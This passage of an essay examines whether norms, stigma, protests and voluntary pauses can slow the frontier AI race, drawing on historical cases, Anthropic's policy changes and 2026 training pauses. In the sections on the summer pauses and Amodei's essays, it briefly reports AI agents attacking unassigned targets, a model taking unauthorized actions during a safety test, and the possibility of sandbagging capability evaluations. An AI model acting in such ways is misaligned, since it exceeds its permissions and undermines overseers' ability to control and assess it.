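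The example exaggerates the choice in one respect, because some caution uses up much less than a company's whole lead. A company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be first.

### Technologies that people passed up

People have sometimes left valuable technologies unused. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where someone had a strong incentive to develop or deploy a technology but held back or went slowly. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the case studies, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from three of them in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

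Geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could offset some global warming. Korzekwa puts the benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the costs at $1 billion to $10 billion, so even the lowest benefit is a hundred times the highest cost. Yet no government has done it, and climate scientists and activist groups have prevented most of the research. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments needed to show that.

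Many countries have limited nuclear power, sometimes losing tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year as a result. Italy banned it, and according to Korzekwa, American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Building fewer plants also meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Costs had fallen with experience until about 1970, then began to rise.

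The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers ran no such trial of a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when they support enforced rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would probably have suffered much more than a fine, because doctors would have shunned it. The regulators also had little reason to give in, because people blame officials who approve something harmful but rarely those who block something useful. At an AI company, by contrast, the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough also gain from releasing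 it.

These cases are weaker evidence than the sums make them seem. Korzekwa's own main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted, since most of the benefits would have gone to the public. Pfizer, for example, could not have collected the value of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI Impacts also looked for cases of restraint, so its cases cannot show how often restraint fails.

The taboo on geoengineering research has proved fragile, too. In 2006 a leading climate journal published a paper by Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, on cooling the planet with aerosols. Within two years the annual number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. Some of the research is now done for profit, and in 2025 the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop particles and equipment that it hopes to sell to governments.

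### A weapons ban with great powers outside it

Arms control is closer to the two-company example, because a country that gives up a weapon may face an enemy that kept it. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel land mines, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

The norm still seems to have influenced one of them, the United States. It is known to have used only one antipersonnel munition in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, though it kept a stockpile and reserved the right to use it. But it fought few wars in that period in which mines would have helped much, so stigma may not fully explain its restraint.

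Russia, by contrast, laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine after invading in 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments argued that they could not do without a weapon that a dangerous neighbor was using freely. Most other members stayed, many of which have no such neighbor. The norm gave way where competition was strongest, which is a bad sign for the AI industry, where every important developer competes with the others.

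Secretly breaking an agreement can do more damage than openly refusing to join it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The treaty had no inspectors, and Moscow did not admit to the program until 1992. Korzekwa cites it as the best example of a government secretly doing what others would condemn.

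The next table compares these cases with frontier AI. The entries are rough judgments.

| Case | What someone could gain by breaking ranks | Who could do it | How easy it is to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Little private profit so far; large public benefits | Many governments | Small tests easy, a full program very hard |
| Nuclear power | Moderate profit | Dozens of governments and utilities | Very hard |
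| Challenge trials | Some savings in time and money | Drug companies with a candidate vaccine | Hard, since regulators must see the results |
| Land mines | A cheap defense, but little profit | Almost any army | Stockpiles easy, wide use hard |
| Frontier AI | Very large profit and perhaps military power | A few American companies and several Chinese ones | Release very hard, training and internal use fairly easy |

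AI has by far the greatest expected profit. Anthropic alone had a market value of about $1 trillion in late November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). It helps that there are few companies, because each can watch the others and an agreement signed by a handful would cover most of the frontier. Concealment is a serious problem. Korzekwa notes that inspectors would soon recognize a nuclear plant under construction, but might struggle to tell whether a data center is training an AI model or updating a search engine.

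AI also leaves less room for exceptions. If France builds nuclear plants and Italy doesn't, Italy still avoids most of the risk that worried it. A single sufficiently dangerous AI system could threaten everyone, so Korzekwa thinks a norm as effective as the one against unsafe nuclear plants might still not be enough.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders believe that competition can also make companies safer. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company shows that a responsible practice is feasible, and its rivals copy it to keep up. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

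In the two-company example, this means raising s for the rival. There is some evidence that it works. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on those frameworks. But publishing a framework is visible and requires little sacrifice, whereas recruits cannot easily reward a company for delaying a model they have never heard of.

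Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he regards even Anthropic's best practices as "woefully inadequate". Amodei also concedes that the method works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for being first.

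The commenter RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position with rough numbers in a reply to StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If the probability that things go well is 80% when Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

The conclusion depends on what Anthropic's presence does to everyone else. If it has a one-in-four chance of finishing first, staying in the race raises the overall probability of a good outcome from 60% to 65%:

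0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%

If a careful company's participation also makes every company hurry, and that lowers the odds of a good outcome by more than five percentage points, the world would be better off without it. Nobody has measured either the benefit of its participation or the harm from the hurry. The larger weakness is that any company can make the same argument by treating itself as the careful one. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each reasoned this way about an older rival. An argument that every competitor can use to justify racing cannot support a norm against racing, even if it is true of one of them.

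Some people who once sympathized with Anthropic no longer do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic was still committed to making companies compete on safety.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a test of whether a public promise can survive competition. Anthropic used to describe the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind.

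Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that commitment. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It kept its existing safeguards, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, which the old policy would have required at a later stage.

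Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

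An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
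- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

Anthropic has in effect promised to behave like a norm follower in Bicchieri's sense, who cooperates if others do. Two companies with this policy could slow down together, but they could also race indefinitely, each waiting for proof that the other is cooperating. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and it has not promised to delay when it doesn't know.

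Competition was only part of the explanation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing it might trigger a pause lasting years. He also described a gray zone in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but has no convincing evidence that it is high. Anthropic had been in that zone for nine months over whether its models could help novices make biological weapons. He feared that a company that stopped alone in the gray zone would seem to be raising a false alarm.

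The old promise had also been weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

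Public criticism did not reverse the decision. After readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, according to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy. Being free to pause puts the company at no competitive disadvantage until it does so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

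### The pauses of summer 2026

Within weeks, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training anyway. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. OpenAI acted partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face and partly because its tests suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyberattack abilities.

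About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

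These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping. Both companies gave up some training time while competing to advance their AI and preparing to sell shares to the public. But each was reacting to its own embarrassing failure, and the pauses came so close together that neither company fell far behind. The companies also had selfish reasons to fix systems that had attacked outsiders. Adler told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

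Nolan reported that OpenAI started on a stronger model on August 28, only ten days after it announced the slowdown. By then OpenAI may have fixed the problems it had found, in which case restarting was consistent with what it had said. Outsiders could not tell whether it had fixed them, because OpenAI had not published a test it had to pass before restarting.

### Amodei's essays and the six-week delay

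On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and in the Hugging Face break-in a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

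He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Current models were a "gold mine" by comparison, and an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
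2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all three companies, so it has the most to lose if they train less. Agreeing in principle committed the three companies to little, since none had to slow down until the rest did. The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" had taken the same conditional position in July.

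In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had acted alone in delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, which makes it better evidence of restraint than the summer pauses. It also seems to go beyond what Anthropic's own policy required, since by his account American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

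Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Two analyses have estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress, using a computer model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model simulates how progress might speed up as AI takes over the research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so most of the progress continues. *A 60-day waiting period would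 delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study the waiting periods.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
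| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months later; about 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

A 14-day wait has a greater effect than a six-week delay because it recurs with every new model and slows the research itself. The two analyses use the same model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Even so, none of the estimates comes close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

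The six weeks can also be judged by progress on security and alignment, which is what Anthropic wanted the time for. A company could make real progress on both even if the pause barely delayed the arrival of dangerous models. It will be hard to check whether Anthropic did. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that a fake pause announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower.

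Critics who wanted a full stop were unimpressed. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises an earlier comparison of the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had likened Amodei's first proposal to slowing to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he changed the figure to 85.

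Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the morning of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's price is weak evidence, since the shares had fallen the week before and other news may have moved them, but it doesn't support the idea that markets treat any delay as a disaster. The shares may have held up partly because the delay was estimated to slow progress only slightly, which would do the company little harm. A real test of the two-company example would be a delay long enough for a company to lose its lead, and that has not happened.

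### Where China fits

American companies could in theory agree among themselves, or Congress could make them, but neither an agreement nor a law would bind developers in China. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

A lead of that size leaves room for a short delay, since six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it can also hold China back in other ways, such as by controlling exports of advanced chips. But a slowdown of one or two years is longer than the whole lead, so it would require either a wider lead or Chinese cooperation. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he considers an international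 agreement close to essential.

The evidence from Chinese developers is mixed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was artificial general intelligence, and that its main obstacle was the American ban on selling it advanced chips, not a lack of money. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for serious dangers. A promise to test is weaker than a promise to slow down, and DeepSeek released its R1 model a month later without a safety framework of the kind its American rivals had published. Like several Chinese developers, it let anyone download the model, so it could not withdraw the model if it later changed its mind.

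The Chinese government has also shown both caution about AI and a desire to spread its use. In September 2024, one of its standards committees issued a framework that lists the danger that AI systems might seek power and try to take control from humans. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, so the state is willing to delay a product. But those assessments deal heavily with forbidden political content, and the rules exempt models that are not offered to the public. In August 2025, the government set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and similar products by 2027, which suggests that it does not want to slow down.

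This record does not support the claim that China would race to superintelligence whatever anyone else did, but it also does not show that Beijing would join a slowdown. According to Parekh, neither Washington nor Beijing took up Amodei's proposal in September. Chinese officials can also make the same argument against stopping that Americans make: American companies have better chips and are training ever stronger models, so a Chinese developer that stopped alone would only fall further behind.

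Disapproval from American recruits and customers has little effect on a company in Hangzhou or Beijing. Scientists may have more influence, since they read each other's work and meet across borders. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, has signed joint statements with Western colleagues calling for international red lines on AI. Chinese scientists also quickly condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies.

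Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to test China's intentions through negotiation. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but go no faster than they needed to stay ahead. Amodei thinks this concedes too much. For now the two governments have taken a smaller step, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. Around a state visit in September, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

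## Campaigns to stigmatize AI companies, and the backlash

No law or treaty yet makes the frontier AI companies slow down, so some campaigners are trying to shame them into it. The campaigners disagree about whether to condemn a practice, such as letting AI systems build their own successors, a company that does it, or everyone who works there. MADD faced a similar choice when it changed its name from Mothers Against Drunk Drivers to Mothers Against Drunk Driving, to condemn the act rather than the people.

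| Target | How the accused can escape the stigma | Main risk for the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A practice | Stop doing it | Outsiders may not be able to tell who still does it |
| A company | Change course and convince its critics | A company that responds may fall behind one that ignores criticism |
| Everyone who works there | Resign | The people most likely to object from inside may leave first |

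Stigma gives people a reason to behave better only if behaving better removes the stigma. If people despise an engineer for working at a frontier company no matter how carefully she works, she has a reason to leave but no extra reason to be careful while she stays.

### Miller's case for moral stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has argued since 2023 that moral disgust could slow AI more than any regulation. The process he describes has five steps:

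1. Something makes the public angry. Films and novels have already taught people to fear AI, so mass unemployment, disturbing sexual uses or a killing carried out with AI could turn that fear against real companies.
2. AI research loses its prestige. Friends and relatives disapprove of it, and researchers who are used to admiration move to other well-paid work. Miller thinks they would give in more easily than researchers in fields such as behavior genetics, who have had decades to get used to hostility.
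3. Investors who already avoid tobacco or weapons start to avoid AI. The stigma spreads from an AI lab to its parent company, which then has a reason to sell the lab or close it.
4. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal services stop dealing with AI companies to protect their own names.
5. Governments pass strict laws because voters want them, and people who think the work is evil report anyone who breaks them.

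Miller first predicted this and later recommended it. He called on critics to denounce the industry's leaders, investors and staff, including those who work on safety, as people doing evil. He would forgive anyone who resigned and blew the whistle. He rejects violence because he thinks a movement that uses it almost always loses its moral standing.

The first step may produce anger at the wrong thing. Outrage over job losses or sexual chatbots could lead to rules on those issues without restricting the training of more powerful models. One of Miller's readers pointed out that disgust at sexual content hasn't gotten the internet or video games banned. The same reader thought AI's enormous expected profits set it apart from human cloning, which Miller cites as a successful taboo. Miller answered that the benefits of very advanced AI are speculative, and that a public that had come to despise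 the technology wouldn't believe in them.

Older industries offer a partial test of the investment step. The economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than in comparable firms. Those shares also earned higher returns, as one would expect if some buyers stayed away and the rest paid less. Stigma probably made raising money more expensive for these companies, but they kept finding investors. Anthropic had even less trouble. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, with protesters outside its headquarters, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion by the close, according to Nolan. Its value later fell to around $1 trillion, but nothing suggests that stigma was the reason.

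Losing talent is a more serious threat to a frontier company, which depends on a small number of experts who could easily find other work. Amodei's account of recruits who turned down his rivals suggests that companies notice when this happens. But a rich company can pay people to put up with disapproval. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski reported in 2018 that chief executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned more than similar executives elsewhere, apparently as compensation for the stigma.

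### Objections to condemning individuals

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects that treating people as morally reprehensible will be unproductive where no fairly widespread norm forbids what they are doing. He doesn't think such a norm yet covers people who speed up a dangerous technology while sincerely believing that their involvement improves the outcome. He is unsure whether milder social costs would help.

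He does see a strong existing norm against hiding or downplaying such a danger. An executive who privately expects a serious chance of catastrophe but tells the public something more reassuring is breaking a rule nearly everyone accepts, while an ordinary engineer at the same company usually isn't. Campaigners could use this distinction now, without first persuading anyone that building advanced AI is wrong, but doing so would not help stop a company that was frank about the risk.

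Greenblatt's objection can't hold for every new norm, since somebody has to begin disapproving before disapproval is common. Another participant in the same discussion imagined a business owner who refuses to work with liars in a society that tolerates lying. The owner would lose some customers but might gather a circle of trustworthy partners. Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs start the same way. The example works because the partners want to deal with honest people and so gain by joining, whereas an AI engineer whom strangers denounce online gains nothing by agreeing with them.

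Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wants heavy social consequences for the people responsible for building superhuman AI, and none for people merely associated with AI, such as developers of self-driving cars or people trying to stop superhuman AI. Miller largely agreed, and wished there were better words for the two kinds of AI work. The narrower target is fairer and gives the companies fewer allies. Federal officials in 1970 worried that campaigns against drinking and driving seemed to accuse the three-quarters of drivers who drank, and a campaign against "AI" would similarly accuse most of the people it needs to persuade.

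Even Habryka's line doesn't settle whether someone who studies alignment inside a frontier company is responsible for what the company builds. An alignment researcher at OpenAI told Miller and others that their tactics would not work on him. He found the comparisons with Nazi officials in that discussion abhorrent and said they made him less willing to talk to the people making them, though he was still open to hearing from people who disagreed with him. One person's reaction proves little, and people often deny that shame affects them. But he belongs to the group that Miller wants to shame, and he already took the danger seriously.

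Others suggested condemning the work rather than the person, for instance by telling a young researcher that the work is evil. They argued that someone who has been called evil has little reason to keep talking. Miller replied that ten years of polite conversation between safety experts and AI developers had not slowed anything down.

Stigma could change a company for the worse. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 20 care a great deal about safety and 80 care much less. If condemnation drives out half of the first group and 5% of the second, the lab loses 14 people, and the share who care a great deal about safety falls from 20% to about 12%. Whether this makes the world safer depends on how much losing 14 researchers slows the lab down, and on how much the ten careful ones were achieving. If they had little influence, their departure does little harm, and they may be free to say more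 outside the lab, as Coxon was.

### Shame, praise and radical allies

Campaigners can also praise those who behave well. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, studied the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions. She argues that the first governments to join did so mainly because they wanted to be seen as leaders and campaigners praised them for it, not because laggards were shamed or because they were imitating other countries. She even thinks opposition from great powers such as the United States, Russia and China helped the norms spread.

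Praise brought in governments that gave up relatively little, but the great powers stayed outside, and the frontier AI companies are in the great powers' position. Still, a company that wants recruits and a good reputation might like to be the first to accept an outside auditor, and campaigners could make sure it got the credit.

Shaming has a mixed record with governments. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton compared 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 and found that governments often continued abuses after international bodies or the press had exposed them. Some reduced one kind of abuse and increased another. Since the worst governments attract the most criticism, her comparison can't fully separate the effect of shaming from how abusive the governments already were.

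An experiment with drunk drivers tested something close to Miller's offer of forgiveness. In the late 1990s, police in Canberra, Australia, randomly assigned 900 drunk drivers to court or to a meeting with their families, friends and members of the community. The meetings followed the criminologist John Braithwaite's idea that shame works best when people condemn the act and then welcome the offender back. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and Daniel Woods reported in 2000 that drivers who attended meetings went on to commit slightly more offenses than those sent to court, about six more a year per 100 drivers. In a parallel trial, young violent offenders who attended meetings committed 38 fewer a year per 100 offenders than those sent to court. The courts could suspend a driver's license and the meetings could not, which may explain the result for drivers.

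Whether radical groups help moderate ones seems to depend on the radicals' tactics. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 people about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderates.

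Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory when they surveyed British adults before and after Just Stop Oil activists blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became somewhat more favorable to Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group.

Violence carries a greater risk. In a 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s, the political scientist Omar Wasow concluded that nonviolent black-led protests moved nearby white voters toward the Democrats. Violent ones moved white voters toward the Republicans in 1968 by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, which he thinks was enough to decide the presidential election. These findings are compatible, since a moderate group may gain supporters while the cause it shares with the radicals loses an election. None of the three studies measured whether the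 targeted organizations changed their behavior.

AI's critics have already faced this problem. On April 10, 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and the authorities accused a 20-year-old. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported the following week that two groups that protest against AI development had faced questions about the attack.

### What the protesters have asked for

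The largest of that year's San Francisco protests in these reports took place on July 11. Hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*. The organizer, Stop The AI Race, demanded only that each lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same.

The demand suits the race between two companies, where neither wants to stop first. A company could agree without losing ground to a rival, so a refusal would be hard to explain. Demis Hassabis had already said in January that he would be open to such a pause. The organizer Michael Trazzi insists in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* that a chief executive's vague expectation is no substitute for a commitment. Even a firm commitment could go unused for years, because each company would need proof that the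 others had stopped.

A precise demand can attract people who dislike general campaigns. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a march against AI as such, but came because he admired how carefully the organizers had framed their request. Trazzi quotes an estimate that about half the marchers came from the AI safety world and half from groups with other concerns, such as opposition to data centers. A mixed coalition brings in more people, but a company could satisfy some of them by moving a data center.

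Turnout has not grown steadily. About two dozen people came to a September rally outside a technology conference, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported around a hundred people standing in the rain outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the day the company went public. There was also a protest in New York. San Francisco police arrested about four people, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

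The November organizers, Ban RSI (2026), are named for recursive self-improvement. They propose forbidding large companies from using any AI more powerful than today's for AI research. Stronger models would need safeguards against helping with such work, like the current ones against helping hackers. Testers would try to break these safeguards. Companies could still use powerful AI for monitoring and for safety research that clearly doesn't make AI more capable.

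This campaign targets a practice and sets a line that companies can be asked not to cross. The organizers drew it at the present level of capability because everyone could easily agree on that point, much as lawmakers once had to choose some blood alcohol limit for drivers. They say the ban would let progress continue at its current speed but keep it from accelerating. They aren't asking any company to pause alone, though they would welcome a full pause if the companies could coordinate one.

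Enforcing the limit would be harder than defining it. A model that finds errors in code helps both safety and capability researchers, so someone would have to judge which uses "clearly" don't add to capabilities. All of this would happen inside the company. The organizers suggest measuring models by cost and by a general capability index, though they admit that companies might deliberately underperform on the index. They planned to take the demand to California's State Capitol on December 7, which makes sense because only an inspector could detect the practice.

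Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that on December 2, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how rarely they take drastic measures. Miller argues more harshly that people who say someone is endangering their children, yet stay polite, don't sound as though they mean it. But people can believe the danger is grave and still doubt that drastic measures would reduce it.

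### Anthropic and its former allies

Anthropic drew the November protest partly because its critics know it well. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Nolan reports that prominent people in the AI safety community now regard the company as a threat. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler told her. Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke at the protest.

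In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's staff are far too confident that they can manage recursive self-improvement safely. He also believes that the company's example pushes OpenAI to pursue it harder, and that the regulations Anthropic supports are too weak to make the world safe. He acknowledges that its employees work hard on safety and feel that their critics overgeneralize about them.

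The effect of pressuring Anthropic depends heavily on Raemon's second claim. In the two-company example, shaming only the company that responds gives the other the lead. But if OpenAI is largely reacting to Anthropic, pressure on Anthropic would slow them both. Nobody outside the companies has good evidence about how far one lab's plans depend on another's.

Anthropic rejects the charge that it has abandoned its purpose. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and said "we remain true to our vision". Its listing documents warned investors of the danger, and by Greenblatt's test that candor counts in its favor. But candor doesn't address Raemon's objection to what the company does.

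The protesters' familiarity with Anthropic also shaped the protest, which Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, criticized as too friendly. Some signs carried jokes only insiders would understand, and one read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took back the microphone to explain that he meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thought reporters would see a family quarrel and conclude that nothing urgent was at stake.

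He decided that a harsher protest would not alienate Anthropic's more careful staff. In 2022 he had helped organize a strike of graduate students at the University of California, most of whom liked their own advisers. The organizers told everyone the dispute was with the university, and the professors he spoke to understood. The comparison supports condemning a company but not its employees. But Anthropic's employees own shares in the company and many joined because of its mission, so they may take an attack on it more personally than a professor takes a strike over pay.

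Tadepalli also quotes a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun, who wrote that some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its rivals did not. By her account, Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. If so, the protests had reached some employees but had not persuaded Amodei.

The Axios article *Anthropic's lonely island* (July 2026) described the company as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight, including those over military use and open-weight models. Its opponents in Washington think it exaggerates the danger of AI, and the protesters outside its offices think it is making that danger worse.

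### How defenders of an old norm fight back

People who benefit from an established norm, or simply believe in it, usually start defending it before a new one spreads. Alan Bloomfield called them "norm antipreneurs" in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015). He thinks scholars had neglected them because most research was on successful campaigns to change norms.

A reformer has to show both that the present rule causes harm and that a better one is available. An antipreneur defending the present rule needs to rebut only one of these claims. He can dispute the harm by calling the reformers alarmist. Or he can point out that their remedy is untested and may be disruptive, and describe them as naive dreamers or dangerous radicals. Such backlash presents the reformers as the threat. When labor activists sought worldwide standards for working conditions, for example,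 governments in developing countries called the plan protectionism by the rich North.

Psychology also favors those who defend the existing norm. Bloomfield cites the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people generally question an old idea only after it has failed catastrophically, and even then tend to keep it unless a credible alternative is ready. Critics of AI companies want the norm to change before a catastrophe, when people are least inclined to change it.

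Formal rules can add to the advantage, as they did in whaling. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters vote to change its quotas. Opponents of whaling recruited 22 new members between 1979 and 1982, won the vote and set commercial quotas to zero. The same rule then protected their ban. In 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, so Japan would have needed about 89 new allies to reach three-quarters if nobody changed sides. (Bloomfield's figure of about 45 is too low.) But the rule could not stop Japan from leaving the commission in 2019 and resuming commercial whaling.

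Antipreneurs also try to keep a new norm from gaining precedents, such as state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on these laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

### The resistance to drunk-driving reform

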